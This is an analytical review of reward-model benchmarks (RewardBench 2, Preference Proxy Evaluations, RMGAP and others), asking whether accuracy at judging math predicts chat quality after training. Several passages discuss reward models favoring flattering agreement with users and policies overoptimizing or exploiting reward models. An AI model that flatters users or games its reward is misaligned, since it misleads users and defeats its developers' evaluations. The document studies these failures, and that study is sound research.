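A reward model that is good at detecting wrong answers might also resist flattery, at least when the flattering answer is false. In the earlier example, raising the correctness bonus from 3 points to 5 would make the correct answer, "6", beat "5", even with the agreement bonus unchanged.

Some of Fein and colleagues' results fit this. The two Skywork Qwen models differ mainly in size, and the larger one was better at telling correct GSM8K solutions from wrong ones and switched to the user's wrong answer less often on all four question sets. The larger model was also the most accurate of the five on GSM8K, while the DeBERTa model was the least accurate and switched most. Among the other three models, the pattern reverses. The Allen Institute model, for example, was second best in accuracy but second worst at resisting the user's wrong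 answer. Across all five, accuracy and resistance have a rank correlation of 0.6, which is far from significant.

More importantly, the team tested only questions where the reward model had already scored the correct option highest. Some of those choices were lucky guesses, particularly for the DeBERTa model, but luck can't plausibly explain a 75.6% switch rate in a model that usually recognizes correct solutions. A reward model can evidently recognize the right answer and still score agreement higher.

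According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, larger language models can be more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what the user believes, not because they know less. This doesn't contradict the result for the two Skywork models, since Fein and colleagues' prompts stated the user's answer outright, leaving nothing to infer. In conversation, people often reveal their opinions indirectly.

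An answer can also flatter the user without saying anything false. The same survey describes answers that argue for the user's belief and leave out the evidence against it. Each sentence may be true, so a reward model trained to find errors has nothing to penalize. Detecting the problem requires noticing the omission, which comparing final answers does not test.

Robustness in math or code is no evidence of robustness in chat when the answer is a matter of taste. In one of Shapira and colleagues' test prompts, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue. No color is a wrong answer, so every color earns the same bonus for correctness, and any bonus for agreement decides the result. The same goes for much of what people ask chatbots to judge, such as a poem, a business name or a plan for the weekend. A reward model could have perfect accuracy in math and still push a policy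 toward praising all of them.

Human votes may not reveal this either. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, a reward model learns to favor agreement whenever annotators favor it on average, measured in log-odds. If annotators choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that doesn't 60% of the time, the model scores the agreeing answer about 0.4 points higher. The researchers conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as on Chatbot Arena.

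Researchers could test for this kind of flattery without knowing which answer is best. They could have a reward model score a warm review and a critical review of the same poem, changing only whether the user says they are proud of the poem or unhappy with it. If the higher score goes to whichever review matches the user's opinion, the model is rewarding agreement. Some of this shift may be reasonable, because a discouraged beginner and a confident one may need different reviews, so the test would measure how much the user's opinion affects the scores but not how much of that effect is an error.

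## Whether the same reward models rank alike in both settings

If the ranking claim is true, reward models that do well in math also do well in chat. Several benchmarks provide a rough test of this claim because they score the same reward models on math and on more conversational requests. But they use fixed answers, so they measure how well a reward model chooses among them, not how well it withstands optimization.

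### How RewardBench 2 builds its subsets

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. In five of them, a reward model scores four answers and gets credit only if it scores the one correct answer highest, so random guessing gets 25% on average. About 70% of the prompts come from people's conversations with chatbots.

| Subset | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | How the team labeled the answers |
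|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | It responds to a slightly different request | By construction |
| Factuality | 475 | It contains a factual error | Two language models had to agree |
| Safety | 450 | It handles a risky request badly | Rubrics and a manual check |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the wrong result | Majority vote and a manual check |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program |
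| Ties | 102 | It isn't one of several correct answers | By hand |

Focus, Factuality and Ties are closest to chat, but none of them tests whether a reward model can tell which of two good answers people would prefer. For Focus, Malik and colleagues had a language model slightly alter users' prompts, then used answers to the altered prompts as the wrong answers. For example, one user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong answers discuss its effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion. A reward model can reject such answers and still favor ones that are too long or too flattering.

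Factuality mixes errors that language models made on their own with errors that the team told them to insert. Reward models missed the natural errors more often. This is a reason to be cautious about RM-Bench, whose chat comparisons use only inserted errors.

Ties uses questions that have many right answers but are still factual, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one. The gap between the two groups should also be larger than the spread among the correct answers.

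### Math and chat scores of 21 leading models

The paper lists scores for the 21 models with the highest averages. Six of them are language models acting as judges, and the other 15 are more conventional reward models. A selection shows how much the subsets can disagree:

| Model | Math, % | Focus, % | Factuality, % | Ties, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 89.8 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 81.1 |
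| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 85.2 | 84.1 | 67.4 | 80.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | 77.6 | 98.4 | 84.6 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 74.9 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 83.7 |
| LMUnit Qwen 72B (judge) | 72.7 | 96.8 | 87.2 | 90.1 |
| Allen Institute Llama 70B | 69.9 | 86.5 | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 97.6 | 68.8 | 76.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is first of the 21 in math and last on Focus. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B is third from last in math and second on Focus. The following correlations, calculated here from the published scores, cover the whole list:

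| Correlation of math with | All 21 models (95% interval) | The 15 that aren't judges (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | −0.51 (−0.77 to −0.09) | 0.27 (−0.28 to 0.69) |
| Factuality | 0.20 (−0.26 to 0.58) | 0.79 (0.46 to 0.93) |
| Ties | 0.11 (−0.34 to 0.52) | 0.13 (−0.41 to 0.60) |

The negative correlation between math and Focus depends on the two Gemini models. Removing them but keeping the other four judges raises the correlation to 0.08.

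Gemini may lead in math because judging a solution takes much the same ability as finding one, as the JudgeBench results suggested. *Confidence as a Reward* found a correlation of 0.83 between how well eight open models from the Llama and Qwen families solved competition problems and how well they scored on RewardMATH. Gemini's low Focus score is harder to explain, but it may come partly from how judges give scores. When Malik and colleagues asked judges to rate each answer from 1 to 10, the judges often gave several answers the same rating, which earned only partial credit. They also asked judges to pick the best of the four answers, and reported whichever method worked better for each model.

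For the 15 conventional reward models, math is linked much more strongly to Factuality than to Focus. This makes sense because math and Factuality both require finding a mistake, while Focus requires noticing that an answer doesn't address what was asked. The moderate link between math and chat on RM-Bench also came from error detection.

The Focus figure is less certain than the others for two further reasons. Seventeen of the 21 models score above 90% on Focus, so the better ones can't score much higher than the rest. Math scores can vary more, but they are based on only 183 prompts, so each has a standard error of about 3.4 points. That is large relative to the standard deviation among the 15 reward models, which is only 5.0 points, and this much noise weakens any correlation.

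### What a list of top models hides

A list of leading models can also make two skills look unrelated, or even opposed, when they aren't. Suppose two unrelated scores are each spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a table includes only models whose scores add up to more than 100. A model with a low score on one test needs a high score on the other to be included, so the correlation among the models in the table is −0.5.

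RewardBench 2 averages six subsets, so the effect on any one pair is weaker. If the six scores were unrelated and equally variable, choosing models by their average could not push the typical correlation below −0.2. The bigger risk is that selection hides a real positive correlation. If each pair of subsets had a correlation of 0.5 across all reward models, and the scores were normally distributed, the correlation would be only about 0.08 among the fifth of models with the highest averages. Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models, so their 21 leaders are roughly the top fifth.

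The obvious remedy is to include weaker models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, gives RewardBench 2 scores for four models outside the top 21, three of which have averages too low for the list. Adding all four to the 15 conventional reward models leaves the correlation between math and Focus almost unchanged, at 0.25. But four models from one developer can't represent all the models the list leaves out.

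A much better calculation is possible with Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, an online catalog of benchmark results that lists question-by-question RewardBench 2 responses for 188 models. With 188 models, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42, narrow enough to distinguish a weak correlation from none.

Even a complete leaderboard would compare only accuracy on fixed answers. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that such accuracy misses weaknesses that appear when a prompt contains typos or an answer changes format. They measure how far a reward model's confidence in the better answer drops after such changes. This test is more sensitive than accuracy because confidence can fall a long way before the model prefers the worse answer, but the researchers still choose which changes to test.

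### Base models and training data

Another part of RewardBench 2 helps explain why math and Focus scores can diverge. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models from several base models, the language models that a developer turns into reward models. They used two sets of comparisons, the Tülu mix with about 270,000 and the Skywork mix with about 80,000. The table averages the best result from each of five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

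| Training data | Average math score, % | Average Focus score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu mix | 63.2 | 73.7 |
| Skywork mix | 63.0 | 89.0 |
| Both | 63.1 | 86.3 |

Changing the data shifted the average Focus score by up to 15 points but had no effect on the average math score. Changing the base model affected math more than Focus. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 69% in math, while those built on the Tülu models averaged 60 to 61%. The best Qwen ones beat reward models ten times their size. On Focus, the averages for the five base models differed by only about 6 points.

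So in this experiment, math scores depended mostly on the base model, and Focus scores depended mostly on the comparisons used in training. Across all 18 combinations of base model and data that the paper lists, including three with 70-billion-parameter models, the correlation between math and Focus scores is −0.20. That is too close to zero to be strong evidence by itself, but it is what we would expect if the two scores had different causes.

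This is a serious problem for the ranking claim, because a developer who picks a reward model by its math score may only be picking a base model that is good at math. The score is weak evidence of any biases in the preference data.

Math results should be a better guide to chat results when the models share training data, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 series allows a rough check. Seven of its eight models were trained on the same 26 million comparisons. The eighth was also trained on comparisons that the developers had discarded, then reused with the preferred and rejected answers swapped.

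| Skywork-Reward-V2 model | RewardBench 2 math, % | Focus, % | RMB helpfulness, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 71.6 | 79.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 72.7 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.2 | 96.6 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.0 | 96.4 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.6 | 89.3 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.4 | 96.0 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.6 | 98.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, extra data | 83.1 | 99.2 | 86.2 |

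RMB is a benchmark of real users' requests in which language models judged the answers. Its helpfulness scores are probably the closest of the three columns to everyday chat, and they are well below the maximum. Math scores correlate at 0.49 with Focus scores and at 0.84 with RMB helpfulness scores. With eight models, only the second correlation is significant at the 5% level.

Size explains much of this agreement. Within each base family, larger models do better at nearly everything, so they would rank similarly on almost any two tests. Across families, the rankings can differ. The smallest Qwen model beats the smallest Llama model by 12 points in math, but they are practically tied on RMB, and the Llama model is 10 points ahead on Focus. A math score therefore looks useful for choosing among sizes within a family and much less useful for choosing between families.

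Further training can also raise scores on some subsets and lower them on others. *VERA* (2026) describes a way of training language models as judges that improved every RewardBench 2 subset except Safety, compared with two other training methods. Math and Focus rose together, but Safety accuracy fell from 81.4% to 50.4% in the 8-billion-parameter judge, whose new training had no safety objective.

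### From benchmark scores to optimized answers

Malik and colleagues also checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model works when it is used to select answers or to train a language model. For selection, known as best-of-n sampling, they had an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best one. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers it picked.

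Scores on the math subset predicted results especially well on two math benchmarks and one coding benchmark, which is direct evidence that skill at judging math carries over to code. The correlations were weaker for IFEval, which tests instruction following, and PopQA, which tests factual recall, but results on those two benchmarks also correlated less with results on the other benchmarks.

Only one of the seven equally weighted benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, consists of open-ended requests. A reward model's conversational ability could therefore have little effect on the overall correlation of 0.87, which is mainly evidence about tasks with checkable answers. Malik and colleagues found that Focus and Ties were less closely related to these results, which they attribute to the lack of any benchmark that tests the same skills.

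The choice of reward models probably matters here too, but in the opposite direction from the leaderboard. The team deliberately trained some reward models on comparisons with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. Including these models widens the range of scores and makes correlations look stronger. The paper gives full results for 17 reward models, three of them trained this way. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-n results is 0.92 for all 17 models and 0.66 without those three.

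The same thing happens with scores that bear more directly on the ranking claim. The correlation between accuracy on the checkable half of Preference Proxy Evaluations and agreement with human votes is 0.93 across all 17 reward models, but 0.63 without the three bad ones. A developer choosing among serious candidates should expect a correlation closer to 0.63.

The order changed under reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the Tülu policy against each of the 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. The policy started at an average of 54.1.

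| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on swapped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

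The three Llama-based reward models had the best benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers, yet PPO against them barely improved the policy. PPO against the highest-scoring one gave an average of 54.5. Among the nine well-matched reward models, benchmark scores differed by 19 points and PPO results by only 1.2. Benchmark scores could be used to identify very bad reward models but not to rank the decent ones.

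This reversal occurred with the same policy and reward models, and both sets of tasks were mostly checkable. A developer who compares best-of-n results in math with PPO results in chat could therefore see the ranking change and wrongly attribute this to the switch from math to chat. The PPO figures are averages across tasks, so they don't show whether the mismatch hurt math and chat equally.

### When the subject changes but the skill doesn't

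*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a newer benchmark, tested 24 combinations of model and scoring method on chat, writing, reasoning and safety, with reasoning prompts taken from math and coding benchmarks. The correlation between pairwise accuracy in reasoning and in chat is 0.93, calculated from the paper's full results. This seems at first to strongly support the claim that the same reward models rank alike in both settings.

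RMGAP, however, measures an unusual skill, which is matching each prompt with the answer whose style suits it best. For each original prompt, language models wrote four answers that differed in stylistic features such as formality, length and technical detail. Another model then wrote a new prompt for each answer, describing a situation in which that answer would be the best fit. For a question about armed robbery, a terse, formal definition suits someone drafting legal documents, while a long, casual explanation suits someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.

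Zhou and Li kept only items with correct answers, checking the math by comparing results and the code by running tests. The reasoning section therefore tests whether a reward model can detect what kind of explanation the user wants in a conversation about math, not whether it can recognize a correct solution.

Poor scoring methods also account for some of the 0.93 correlation. In five of the 24 combinations, a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and RMGAP counts a tie as an error. One of these combinations averages 30%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and very low scores in every subject push the correlation up. But the correlation is 0.97 among the eight conventional reward models, which don't use these ratings, and it is still 0.88 after removing one that scored about 50% everywhere.

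The results from RMGAP and RewardBench 2 are consistent. Reward models keep nearly the same order across subjects in RMGAP, which tests one skill throughout, but their order changes a great deal between RewardBench 2's math and Focus subsets, which test different skills. Fein and colleagues' sycophancy results fit this pattern, since their five reward models ranked in the same order on math and general exam questions when the test was the same. A math test is probably a better guide to chat when it measures something that matters in chat, such as fitting an explanation to the reader, than when it measures only correctness.

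RMGAP has its own limits as evidence about real conversations. Language models wrote all the answers and tailored prompts, and people checked a random 20% of the items. Zhou and Li also didn't optimize any policy against the reward models. Because each tailored prompt signals the desired style, the benchmark can't show which style a reward model favors when the user gives no hint of one.

Results are less encouraging on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which measures how well reward models fit individual users' preferences. InternLM2-20B did worse than its 7-billion-parameter version in all three subject areas, although the two were nearly tied on RM-Bench's hard math comparisons.

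Reward models may differ so little in how well they judge creative writing that there is hardly any ranking for math results to predict. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) collected 1,800 pairs of stories, poems and other pieces in English and Chinese, after removing answers with errors and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators had scored the pieces for creativity, style and emotional effect. Four conventional reward models agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average, close to the 50% expected by chance.

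The task isn't impossible, since a 7-billion-parameter reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict agreed with the annotators on 73.3% of the Chinese pairs, though another of the same size and general design did so on only 50.3%. One of the four conventional models was AceMath-7B, a math specialist that had far outscored the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward on RewardMATH. On the Chinese writing pairs, AceMath scored 53.5% and Skywork-Reward 52.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. The English results are less reliable, because AceMath's scores are almost identical to another model's in every genre, which suggests a copying mistake in the table.

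## From math scores to what chat users prefer after training

Developers need to know whether people will like a chatbot trained with a given reward model, and the reward model's benchmark score doesn't measure that directly. For Preference Proxy Evaluations, Frick and colleagues trained nine chatbots, each on the preferences of a different reward model, and had Chatbot Arena users vote on the results. Of the published experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing whether math scores predict success in chat.

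### Nine reward models, nine chatbots

All nine chatbots started from the same policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts: 7,000 from Arena users, 500 from the training set of the MATH benchmark and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Each reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For every prompt, the answer it scored highest became the "chosen" one and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" one. The drawn ranks were the same for every reward model, so the nine sets of training pairs differed only because the reward models scored the answers differently.

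The team trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the policy more likely to write the chosen answer and less likely to write the rejected one. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log π(chosen)/π_init(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π_init(rejected) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, π and π_init are the probabilities under the current and the initial policy, and β is a weight, here 0.1. The loss starts at log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. The reward model's scores don't appear in the formula. They only decide which answer goes in which place, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

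Chatbot Arena users then compared the nine chatbots and three unmodified Llama models over six days in September 2024, casting 12,190 blind votes, or about 190 for each pair of models. The table compares the resulting Arena scores with three of the benchmark scores for the reward models. The last benchmark score measures how often a reward model agreed with earlier Arena votes.

| Reward model | MATH accuracy, % | MBPP-Plus (code) accuracy, % | Agreement with votes, % | Arena score of the trained chatbot |
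|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 79 | 68 | 66.6 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 71 | 62 | 64.6 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 73 | 44 | 62.1 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 68 | 74 | 59.1 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 71 | 54 | 60.6 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward Llama 8B | 70 | 52 | 62.4 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward Gemma 27B | 63 | 59 | 56.6 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 70 | 58 | 61.0 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 65 | 49 | 59.3 | 1172 |

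The untrained Llama policy scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced chatbots no better than the starting policy. On the Arena scale, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so the best chatbot, 44 points above the worst, would win about 56% of votes against it. Each score has a 95% interval of roughly 9 points either way, which is precise enough to separate the top of the table from the bottom but not to rank the last four.

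### Which scores predicted the votes

The correlation between MATH accuracy and Arena score takes only a few steps. MATH accuracy averages 70.0% and the Arena score averages 1190.2. For each reward model, multiply its distance from the first average by its distance from the second, which for Athene 70B is 9.0 × 25.8. The nine products add up to 483. The squared distances add up to 170 for MATH and 2,432 for the Arena scores, so

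r = 483 / √(170 × 2,432) ≈ 0.75

The same calculation for the other scores gives:

| Reward model's score | Correlation with Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, checked answers | 0.75 | 0.17 to 0.94 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), checked answers | 0.49 | −0.26 to 0.87 |
| MBPP-Plus (code), checked answers | 0.41 | −0.35 to 0.84 |
| IFEval (instruction following), checked answers | 0.16 | −0.57 to 0.74 |
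| GPQA (graduate-level science), checked answers | 0.15 | −0.57 to 0.74 |
| Votes on all prompts | 0.71 | 0.08 to 0.93 |
| Votes on coding prompts | 0.79 | 0.27 to 0.95 |
| Votes on math prompts | 0.57 | −0.16 to 0.89 |

Among subjects with checkable answers, math was the most predictive, as Frick and colleagues also found. They conclude that agreement with human votes predicts the outcome better than correctness scores do. That is true of the average of the five correctness benchmarks, which has a correlation of 0.60. But MATH alone predicts the outcome slightly better than agreement with votes across all prompts. Their conclusion may differ because they correlated rankings rather than scores and compared many measures besides accuracy.

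One of those other measures was how closely a reward model's implied ranking of the 20 language models in the vote data matched the voters' ranking. It had almost no correlation with the Arena scores. Skywork-Reward Gemma 27B matched the voters' ranking best of the nine, yet it agreed with individual votes least often and produced one of the weakest chatbots. Errors on single answers can cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but DPO trains on the single answers. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a shorter account of the project, therefore suggests judging a reward model by its accuracy if it will be used to train a policy, and by its rankings if it will be used to evaluate finished models.

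Frick and colleagues also recalculated the Arena scores with style control for length and Markdown. The correlation with these scores fell from 0.75 to 0.72 for MATH correctness, from 0.41 to 0.40 for code correctness, and from 0.71 to 0.66 for agreement with human votes. This is mildly good news for math tests, since it suggests that they predict more than a preference for long answers. But the adjustment moved no trained chatbot by more than 7 points, so the experiment provides little evidence about reward models that push a policy hard toward length or formatting.

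A reward model's weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average did. The team sorted the vote data into six categories, such as easy prompts, hard prompts and math, and put each category's scores on a common scale. They summarized each reward model by its score in its best category, its worst, or something in between. For nearly every measure, the correlation with Arena scores rose as the summary moved toward the worst category, and for accuracy it peaked at 0.80.

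They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak. If so, a high math score can't make up for a weakness elsewhere, and a math-only test would miss that weakness. The numbers are weak support for this, however. Agreement with votes on coding prompts alone reaches 0.79 without any search for weak spots, and nine reward models are too few to distinguish 0.80 from the 0.71 for all prompts.

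### What nine reward models can show

With nine data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation for MATH is above that, so the link is probably not pure chance, but its confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.94. A correlation of 0.17 would be nearly useless to a developer, while one of 0.94 would make most chat testing unnecessary.

Searching many measures for the best predictor adds to the doubt. Frick and colleagues report 25 correlations for the correctness benchmarks and 49 for the vote data. If none of these measures had any real connection with the Arena scores, about two of the 74 correlations would still exceed 0.67 on average. For accuracy on the five checkable benchmarks alone, the chance of at least one correlation above 0.67 would be about 12%, assuming the five are independent.

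Individual reward models also strongly affect the results. Athene 70B ranks first in both math and the votes, and without it the math correlation drops to 0.61, which is no longer significant. Without either Athene model, the correlation is 0.58. There is some reason to exclude both, because they share several authors with the benchmark. The team may be good at building reward models that suit Arena users, in which case the high math scores would be a by-product.

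The gap between math and code also depends on one reward model. InternLM2 7B chose the correct program only 44% of the time, worse than guessing, but the chatbot trained with it ranked third. Without this reward model, the correlation for code rises from 0.41 to 0.72, and the correlation for math is 0.73. A low MBPP-Plus score also may not indicate poor judgment of code, since a preference for length can produce one by itself. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that math predicts chat better than code does.

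The correlation also depends on how math is scored. The 0.75 comes from accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. Frick and colleagues also measured how well each reward model's scores separate correct from incorrect solutions over all 32 answers to each problem. This tests a very similar skill on the same solutions, and they describe it as the better predictor across benchmarks. For math, though, the published figures give a correlation of only 0.52.

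A straight line fitted to the nine points predicts an Arena score 2.8 points higher for each extra percentage point of MATH accuracy, but its predictions are typically off by about 12 points. Athene 8B, ArmoRM, Skywork-Reward Llama and InternLM2 20B all scored 70 or 71% on MATH, yet the chatbots trained with them have Arena scores from 1173 to 1209, which is most of the table's range.

The team chose popular, general-purpose reward models with high RewardBench scores, expecting them to be the hardest to tell apart. A narrow range of scores usually weakens correlations, so a more varied set of reward models might show a stronger link between math and Arena scores. Within this group, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with Arena scores. A math score from Preference Proxy Evaluations, where the same language model wrote both the correct and the incorrect solutions, is evidently more useful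 than a high score on the older RewardBench.

### Math in the training data and in the votes

The experiment doesn't fully separate math from chat. The training prompts included 500 from MATH, so a reward model that judges math well gave its policy better training in math. Arena users also ask math questions, which make up 16% of the benchmark's vote data. Some of the correlation may therefore exist only because reward models that judge math well produce chatbots that are better at math.

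This overlap can't plausibly account for the whole result. Suppose voters found the best and worst chatbots equally good at everything except math, and that math made up 16% of these votes too. The better chatbot would then have needed about 89% of the math votes to win 56% overall. A gap that large is unlikely between two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model. Frick and colleagues didn't publish the trained chatbots' Arena scores on non-math prompts alone, which would have settled how much the overlap matters.

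The vote-based predictor has a similar advantage, because the 7,000 Arena training prompts came from the same pool of 50,000 conversations as the votes used to test the reward models. Agreement with votes was therefore measured on the same kind of prompt that the policies trained on, but MATH still predicted the outcome about as well.

### How little pressure one round of DPO applies

The biggest limitation for judging robustness is that training gave the policies little chance to exploit the reward models. Each chosen answer was the best of 16 from the initial policy, which corresponds to about 1.8 nats of optimization pressure. If training made a policy wordier or more flattering, no reward model scored its new answers, so none could push it further in that direction. An exploit that appears in one answer out of 10,000 would turn up in only about 13 of the 128,000 answers.

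The low Arena scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. The Nemotron chatbot ended 6 points below the untrained policy, but a single score at the end of training can't show whether it learned to exploit its reward model or simply learned nothing useful from it.

Frick and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning with PPO may depend more on how robust a reward model is to optimization. Their benchmark includes measures of this, such as the accuracy of the chosen answer at the end of a best-of-32 curve. These measures correlated less well with the Arena scores than simple accuracy did, but the team suggests they may become useful with algorithms more prone to overoptimization. So the 0.75 is evidence that accuracy in math predicts success in chat after training with less risk of overoptimization, but it leaves open whether robustness in math, as measured by γ for example,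 predicts robustness in chat.

Razin and colleagues point out that during reinforcement learning, a reward model scores only what the current policy writes, so its accuracy on other answers can mislead once the policy's answers have changed. This hardly mattered in the Arena experiment because the answers never changed.

All the models also date from 2024. The best of the nine reward models agreed with two-thirds of the votes, and the policy had 8 billion parameters. A stronger policy might find exploits that this one missed, while a newer reward model might have fewer.

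### When better reward models improved math but not chat

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) did use PPO. They trained four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion, and used each to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy. At each size, one reward model learned only from UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons based on GPT-4's ratings, and the other from a mix of UltraFeedback and several other datasets, including one of graded math solutions.

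| Reward model | RewardBench score | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K (math) after PPO, % | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) after PPO, % | Average over all tests after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

Before PPO, the policy solved 46% of GSM8K problems and won 5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. PPO greatly improved chat performance with every reward model. Replacing the smaller UltraFeedback reward model with the larger one added 5 points in math but only 0.6 in chat. Ivison and colleagues conclude that better reward models improve math substantially but other skills very little.

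The last row of the table complicates that conclusion. The larger reward model trained on the mix gave the best chat result by almost 5 points but nearly the worst math result, so choosing among these four by math results would have missed the best one for chat. The math differences are also less certain than they look, because every GSM8K score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a test of only 200 problems and a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 70-billion-parameter reward models also ran with a weaker KL penalty, so they differed from the smaller ones in more than size.

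Under best-of-16 sampling, the policy's answers chosen by the two larger reward models solved 67.0% and 67.5% of the math problems, compared with 60.5% for either of the smaller ones. On AlpacaEval 2, the same two larger models scored 22.4% and 19.0%, the highest and lowest of the four. The reward model with the best math result under best-of-16 sampling therefore had the worst chat result, although it had the best chat result after PPO.

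The team also trained its best policy for three passes through the prompts instead of one. Its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising. Its IFEval score peaked halfway through the first pass and its GSM8K score peaked at the end of that pass, and both then fell. Weakening the KL penalty had a similar effect. Chat scores were best at the lowest setting tested, but math scores dropped.

This looks like overoptimization that appears in the checkable tasks but not in chat. Ivison and colleagues point out that this is likely because AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 as its judge and the reward model was trained on GPT-4's ratings, so a policy that better fits the reward model's preferences also better fits the judge's. Chat quality may really have kept improving, or the judge may have shared the reward model's errors. Human votes at several points during training could have shown which was true.

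The fall in math scores isn't clear evidence of exploitation in math either. The policy was trained mostly on general requests, and a model can lose some arithmetic skill while it learns a new conversational style. The policy's falling math scores could still be a useful sign that a chat training run has gone on too long, but that wouldn't make the reward model's math scores useful for this purpose.

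Votes also don't reflect some changes that other tests measure. Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train the same policy on about 34,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena votes. Its average on instruction following, which includes AlpacaEval, rose from 44.2 to 50.7, but its coding score fell from 45.1 to 37.7 and its safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. A policy trained with a reward model that predicts Arena votes well could therefore become worse at writing code.

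### Accuracy and overoptimization with a synthetic gold standard

The Arena experiment needed human votes, which limited it to nine trained chatbots. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* avoided that limit by using reward models in place of people. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model on the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 combinations.

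For each combination, they measured the share of the possible gain that the proxy delivered. If training on the gold standard would raise the gold score from 2 to 8, and training on the proxy raises it from 2 to 5, the share is half. Across the combinations, a proxy's accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with this share of 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under PPO.

They also split the prompts by subject, which allows a check of whether accuracy in one subject predicts results in another:

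| Accuracy measured on | Chat result, best-of-n | Chat result, PPO | Math result, best-of-n | Math result, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Difficult chat | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Safety | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Code | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Math | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.15 |

Under best-of-n sampling, accuracy in math predicted chat results about as well as accuracy on ordinary chat prompts did. Under PPO, the correlation for math fell from 0.56 to 0.19, a much larger drop than for any other subject. Code's correlation under PPO was higher, at 0.44. If the Arena experiment had used PPO, its math correlation might have fallen too.

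The 0.19 is limited evidence for two reasons. The math accuracy came from RewardBench, whose math section partly measures a preference for short answers. Math accuracy also didn't predict math results under PPO, so it can't show much about transfer to other subjects. The team suggests that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO, since a single policy trains on all of them at once.

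The design should also have made transfer easier to find. The ten reward models differ only in how many random label errors they were trained on. Such errors probably make a reward model worse at every subject at once, whereas commercial reward models can be strong in one subject and weak in another. The gold standard was also synthetic in both subjects, so even the math results show how another reward model scored the solutions, not whether they were correct.

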